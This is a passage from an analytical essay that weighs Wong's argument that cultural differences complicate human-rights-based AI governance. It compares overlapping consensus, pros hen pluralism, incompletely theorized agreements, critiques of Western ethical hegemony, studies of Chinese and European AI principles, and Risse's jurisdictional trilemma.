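Human rights law also protects culture directly. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, point to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which give everyone a right to take part in cultural life. This right lets individuals express themselves in their own language and art, and lets communities preserve their heritage and pass it on. If a company trained a music generator on an indigenous people's ceremonial songs without asking, the singers could therefore make a human rights complaint.

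A supporter of the human rights approach could reply to Wong that the approach already includes cultural rights and so does not ignore culture. This reply is only partly successful, because the right to take part in cultural life protects culture as one good among others but does not determine how culture should affect the meaning of privacy or a fair trial. Kriebitz and colleagues also find that AI regulation has given the cultural side of human rights less attention than other risks, which suggests that Wong's complaint about neglect was still partly true five years later.

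Cultural rights have limits too. Kriebitz and colleagues cite a 2007 decision in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court weighed artistic freedom against the rights of others. The court upheld a ban on Maxim Biller's novel *Esra* because it exposed the intimate life of a recognisable former partner. In such disputes both sides hold rights, so neither can prevail just by appealing to culture or human rights.

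The paper also separates cultural difference from a lack of means. Under international law, poorer states are expected to realise rights such as the right to health progressively, as their resources allow. A government that can't yet afford a well-staffed data protection authority may fairly ask for time and foreign help without pretending that its people don't care about privacy.

### What Wong's 2025 chapter adds

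In the abstract of *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*, Wong distinguishes two reasons why human rights have become central to debates about AI. AI can affect people's rights, and rights can serve as the standard for judging and governing AI. This distinction matters for the cultural objection because a critic could agree that a hospital's AI endangers patients' privacy and still doubt that an international list of rights is the best standard for every decision about the system.

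Wong's emphasis has also changed. In 2020 Wong wrote that supporters of human rights in AI governance had neglected culture, unlike human rights theorists, which suggested that the supporters could address the problem by learning from existing theory. In the chapter, Wong starts from a long-standing criticism that universal human rights have failed to accommodate local culture and values, and argues that the same concerns apply to AI. If that is right, human rights do not give AI governance a ready-made solution, because the debate about culture is still unresolved. Wong therefore outlines potential responses and open questions for future research.

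## How other views of universal standards and pluralism compare

Wong is one of many writers looking for AI standards that societies with different values could all accept. These writers disagree about where such agreement could come from, and therefore about when an appeal to culture is a mere excuse.

### Overlapping consensus on human rights

An overlapping consensus, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, is an agreement on shared norms among people who accept them for different reasons. A Buddhist nurse and a Kantian lawyer can agree to ban torture without first settling whose reason is right. The nurse may object to the suffering, and the lawyer may object that torture treats a person as a mere means.

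Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, applies this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true morality couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. Gabriel would rather ask which principles people with different beliefs could fairly accept. Gabriel thinks letting AI follow the principles of justice of the society that uses it works up to a point. American critics of parole algorithms, for instance, appeal to ideas of fairness that already underlie American criminal justice. But decent people in different societies still come into conflict over what is right, AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet, and some societies support oppressive practices. Gabriel therefore looks for a global consensus and considers human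 rights a promising candidate, because scholars have justified them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

Gabriel would consider building limits into AI against oppressive practices even where these "command widespread support". On this view, a government can tell the truth about its culture and still be making an excuse. The limits would cover sincere officials as well as the malicious actors Wong warns about.

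Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), who include Gabriel, make a fuller case in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. They complain that researchers in Western institutions build local values into systems used worldwide, and rarely state those values openly enough for anyone to contest them. They concede that Western states have used human rights strategically, but answer the charge of neo-imperialism by pointing out that anti-colonial movements, indigenous peoples and Arab Spring protesters have claimed those rights too. They treat rights as a baseline "that can then be built on for specific contexts".

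Culture therefore comes in mainly after the baseline is set, whereas Wong thinks the human rights approach needs it from the start. The order matters because designers have no baseline to build on until they know what privacy requires. Two people can agree to ban torture for different reasons, but they agree on little more than the word if they disagree about whether solitary confinement is torture. A 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but interpreted them in substantially different ways. Gabriel recognizes this problem, asks whether the shared terms are "placeholders" that hide disagreement, and concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

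Consensus is even harder to reach on a wider list of rights. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have broad support but give designers little guidance about what to aim for. Rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

### Pros hen pluralism and China's social credit system

Charles Ess approaches the problem through Aristotle's idea of *pros hen*, Greek for "towards one". Aristotle observed that people call a diet healthy because it produces health and a complexion healthy because it is a sign of health, so the two uses differ but both refer to health. Ess (2021) explains in *2021 Summer Issue Special*, the introduction to a journal issue on his work, that very different practices may likewise turn out to be interpretations or applications of one norm. People can then recognise a connection between their cultures without first finding common ground or giving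 up their differences.

Rafael Capurro, another founder of intercultural information ethics, puts more weight on dialogue. In Coeckelbergh's summary, Capurro holds that no culture is complete in itself, so people should try to understand one another before they set rules, and common ground emerges from that conversation.

The Thai philosopher Hongladarom (2021) shows in *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism* where this tolerance might stop. He writes that in traditional Thai culture, people with more power had more privacy. Privacy protects people against the excessive use of power, so a local interpretation that protects only the powerful leaves everyone else exposed. Hongladarom also says that people who justify repression by appealing to rigid cultural differences fall outside ethical pluralism, and he finds the same concern in Wong.

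China's social credit system is a harder case. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, describes it as a patchwork of local experiments, compliance systems for companies and national blacklists for specific violations, though Western accounts often describe it as a single score for every citizen. Risse still finds it alarming because it can affect people's travel, jobs and access to services, and gives them few ways to challenge a decision.

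In the journal issue that Ess introduced, Rockwell Clancy argued that social credit and Western institutions share the goal of large-scale cooperation among strangers. According to Ess's summary, Clancy notes that China ranked last in large cross-national studies of honesty and trust, and attributes this to people's traditional reliance on family and local ties. In Clancy's account, belief in a god who watches and punishes everyone helped strangers in the West trust each other, and social credit partly serves the same function.

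Clancy doesn't intend this as an ethical defence of the system, and it wouldn't succeed as one, because secret police also get strangers to cooperate in a sense. Almost anything a state does points towards an end as broad as large-scale cooperation, but a blacklist that nobody can challenge probably doesn't point towards privacy or fair treatment. The result depends on who picks the end and how broadly they describe it. This is the main weakness of pros hen pluralism, since a government can pick an end that makes its own conduct look good.

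Hongladarom narrows the choice by identifying the shared end with the norms that prevail in today's connected world, including equal rights. He then considers the objection that social credit seems to show these norms don't prevail in China. (He also repeats the mistaken claim that each citizen gets a score.) He replies that even the system's defenders argue within the modern world. He says the Communist Party doesn't want to bring back emperors and eunuchs, and that people in power use what remains of the old order to hide their real agenda.

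This reply may be true, but it concerns what people now believe. Hongladarom accepts that if the world reverted to feudal beliefs, the universal right to privacy would disappear. Pluralists also need some way to say that a campaigner against slavery in 1700 was right, even though her view conflicted with most of the prevailing norms.

Wong comments briefly on social credit in *Technology, AI and ethics*, an interview with Alexander Görlach. He said that it may look like a straightforward violation of individual freedom, but that some people may find it good because it promotes security and stability. He was illustrating how a Confucian perspective could change the way people see a problem, and he did not endorse the system, though the remark sounds like a conflict claim when quoted alone. In the same interview, he worried that China's collectivism might go too far, wanted the country to put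 enough emphasis on human rights, and had reservations about relying on Confucianism alone.

Wong's 2020 argument suggests judging the parts of the system separately. The claim that Chinese people value stability is a reason for, say, a public blacklist of companies that sell contaminated milk. It is a much weaker reason for stopping a journalist from buying a train ticket, and it is no reason for denying her an appeal.

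### Agreeing in practice without shared principles

Some researchers on AI governance want countries to aim for what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a judgment without agreeing on the reasons for it. Two judges, for example, can agree that a police search was unlawful while disagreeing about why privacy matters. The researchers think misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East Asia and the West than people suppose, and the imaginary citizen score is one example. They would also separate matters that need international agreement, such as automated weapons, from matters where regions may reasonably differ, such as health care.

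By this standard, a government makes an excuse when it cites a clash of values to avoid a rule it could accept for its own reasons. For example, a general who doesn't want a machine to start a war by accident has enough reason to accept limits on automated weapons, whether or not he agrees with Kant's ethics.

In 2009, Wong criticised a related strategy, objecting that norms which each culture justifies in its own way may have too little content to require anything. Defenders answer that a norm with several independent justifications is more secure than a norm with only one. Who is right depends on the norm. Hospitals that disagree about the reasons for a norm can still follow "delete the records after five years", but they will disagree about what "use the records responsibly" requires when the police ask for records.

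Governments can also reach practical agreements that harm other people. Two governments might agree to share watchlists of dissidents, one citing harmony and the other security, and their different reasons would do nothing to protect the dissidents. Defenders of practical agreement therefore need a way to judge which agreements are acceptable, and human rights are the obvious place to look for one.

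### Are universal standards themselves the excuse?

Goffi (2021) argues in *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony* that talk of universal values, rather than of cultural differences, covers up self-interest. By Goffi's count, about 70 per cent of the AI ethics documents that reviewers have identified come from the West, which has around 15 per cent of the world's people. He calls this "cosm-ethics", ethical make-up over a struggle for markets and influence. His main example is the European Union, which can't match the United States or China in technology and so, he argues, uses norms to protect its market and gain a place in the competition.

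Goffi may well be right about some of the motives, though a rule that suits European companies can still protect a patient in Nairobi. He is less convincing when he argues that universal values don't exist because, if they did, nobody would have to struggle to establish global ethical rules. People constantly struggle over values they share. Nearly everyone thinks taxes should be fair, yet parliaments argue about tax every year.

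His case also relies on a universal standard, that everyone must respect cultural diversity, for which he cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He rejects "ideological relativism" along with absolutism, but doesn't say which choices a community may not make. He wants ordinary people rather than diplomats to decide what AI should do in their society, which would count against an official who invokes culture without consulting them. Yet he illustrates China's likely resistance to Western norms with a speech by Xi Jinping, which treats a head of state as speaking for the culture.

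Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, looks for an alternative to both universalism and relativism. "Co-genesis" means that ethical values arise between cultures, as people from different traditions work on a problem together. Fairness in AI, for instance, might draw on distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity from the start, instead of beginning as a Western principle that others translate.

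Younas first cites Wong for the relativist position that ethical traditions are closed off from one another. This misreads Wong, whose paper warns against people who abuse such claims. Younas later groups Wong with authors who treat culture as a perspective to manage within a larger ethical scheme. That is closer to Wong's view, because Wong starts from human rights and asks what place culture should have in them.

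Younas cites a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world, in which themes such as fairness, privacy and accountability recur, as evidence that co-genesis is already happening. But Younas identified these themes by interpreting the database's keywords, and the same overlap would appear if drafters everywhere had copied a few influential documents, which would fit Goffi's account of Western dominance just as well.

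Younas would presumably say that the clearest excuse is to declare one's culture complete and refuse to discuss it. That test would identify some officials who use culture as an excuse, but not a delegation that takes part politely in the dialogue and then carries on as before. Younas offers a general orientation rather than a procedure, and doesn't say who decides when the conversation fails.

### Do people mean the same thing by the same words?

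In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) examined Gabriel's worry about placeholders by comparing the eight AI principles of a Chinese national committee with the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group. Both texts call for privacy and fairness. The European text protects privacy from both companies and the state, while the Chinese principles protect it only from companies and malicious outsiders and leave the state full access. On fairness, the European text focuses on discrimination against particular groups, and the Chinese one on upgrading all industries, narrowing regional disparities and preventing data monopolies. European developers "must" make AI fair, while Chinese developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible".

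Fung and Etienne trace the difference over privacy to Confucian respect for the heads of family and state, and to Europe's memory of totalitarianism. This explanation fits their own evidence only partly, since they note that Japan has a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage but low trust in its government. A committee that answers to the Chinese government also has a simpler reason not to restrict that government. Fung and Etienne cite surveys of trust in government to support their claim that Chinese citizens readily accept state access to their data. But people can trust a government in general and still object to a particular use of their data, as the backlash over the Health Code apps suggests.

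The two scholars still find the Chinese and European principles complementary and want countries to adopt both. This could work for fairness, since a government can fight discrimination and regional inequality at the same time. Adopting both sets of privacy principles would first require deciding whether the police need permission to open a citizen's files.

*Lost in Translation* is based on interviews rather than a comparison of documents. The researchers identified 62 candidates who knew both AI and a particular culture well, and interviewed 14 of them, from Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, they asked participants to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context", and then to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI and how to govern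 it.

The participants often understood these values differently from the global frameworks, though they didn't reject them. They treated privacy as a collective matter and took transparency to mean trust and accountability more than technical disclosure. One participant described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data because nobody could explain how a system predicted rain. They saw fairness largely as a matter of inclusion, and another participant said you can't call a system fair "if people cannot even access it".

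Fourteen experts can't represent ten countries, as the researchers acknowledge, and asking experts for definitions "based on your cultural context" encourages cultural answers. The country labels don't always fit. The speaker who explains that Māori people talk about "us" rather than "I" is listed under Bangladesh in the participant table. So the interviews are better evidence of differences between experts than between countries in how they understand these words.

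Both studies give Wong's thesis some support on privacy, but the answers about fairness seem to have less to do with culture. A farmer without electricity or an internet connection can't use an AI service whatever her culture, and farmers in the same position elsewhere would probably make the same complaint.

### Is power the real obstacle?

Coeckelbergh accepts Wong's criticism of the human rights approach and agrees that cultural differences should not be an excuse. But he thinks the main obstacles to a global AI ethics are political. Governments want sovereign control over data and algorithms, and nationalist movements weaken the institutions where people from different countries could talk. Pluralism requires people to be open to one another, which is hard when their governments describe AI as an arms race.

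If moral dialogue fails, Coeckelbergh suggests using an argument from Thomas Hobbes, who held that people accept a common authority to escape a war of all against all. States might similarly accept a minimal contract on AI because unrestrained competition would leave all of them worse off. This could work for dangers that governments fear from each other, but it is less promising for privacy, because citizens often need protection from their own government, which has no obvious reason to bargain for that protection.

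Risse sets a more demanding standard. For AI regulation to serve human rights, a jurisdiction must be able to enforce rules on the main developers and users of AI, have substantial AI development and computing power under its authority, and have a commitment to rights that constrains both the state and the market. No major regime meets all three conditions:

- **China** can enforce its rules and has the technology, but its data protection law gives way to national security, and no independent body meaningfully checks the state's access to data.
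- **The United States** has the technology but weak and fragmented regulation. It still lacked a comprehensive federal privacy law when more than 140 countries had national data protection laws.
- **The European Union** has the strongest commitment to rights, and its AI Act bans social scoring, but American and Chinese companies build most of the frontier systems it regulates.

Risse calls this a trilemma, especially for countries outside the three blocs, which must position themselves towards each bloc and face drawbacks whatever they choose. He concedes that a single jurisdiction could in principle meet all three conditions.

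Hong Kong shows that a cultural argument can achieve little against force. Hongladarom draws on Wong's paper to note that Hong Kong's people share a cultural tradition with the mainland, yet most of them dislike the thought of being completely absorbed into its political system. A common culture therefore doesn't determine people's political values. Risse writes that Hong Kong had common law, independent judges and a free press, but after Beijing imposed a National Security Law in 2020, the authorities arrested activists, lawmakers and journalists.

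Wong can accept much of this objection. His warning about excuses is already partly about power, since it concerns people who use culture to protect what they are doing. It applies equally to people who misuse human rights. Coeckelbergh notes that the United States and the European Union talk about human rights in the context of their competition with China. A government that invokes rights against a rival but ignores them at home is making much the same excuse.

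Wong can also reply that Risse's condition about commitment to rights can't be applied until those rights are specified. Nobody can judge whether a government is committed to privacy without knowing what privacy requires, and the Chinese and European principles both include privacy but differ on what it requires. Countries that have to choose between the blocs face this question too. If Jamaica or Kenya adopted European rules because the alternatives were worse, its people would still have reason to want a say in specifying what those rules mean locally.

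His argument can't bring about the other two conditions. A better account of culture won't get a privacy law through the United States Congress or get data centres built in Europe. Exposing a government's excuses will not restrain it if it has the power to ignore rights and no longer tries to justify itself.
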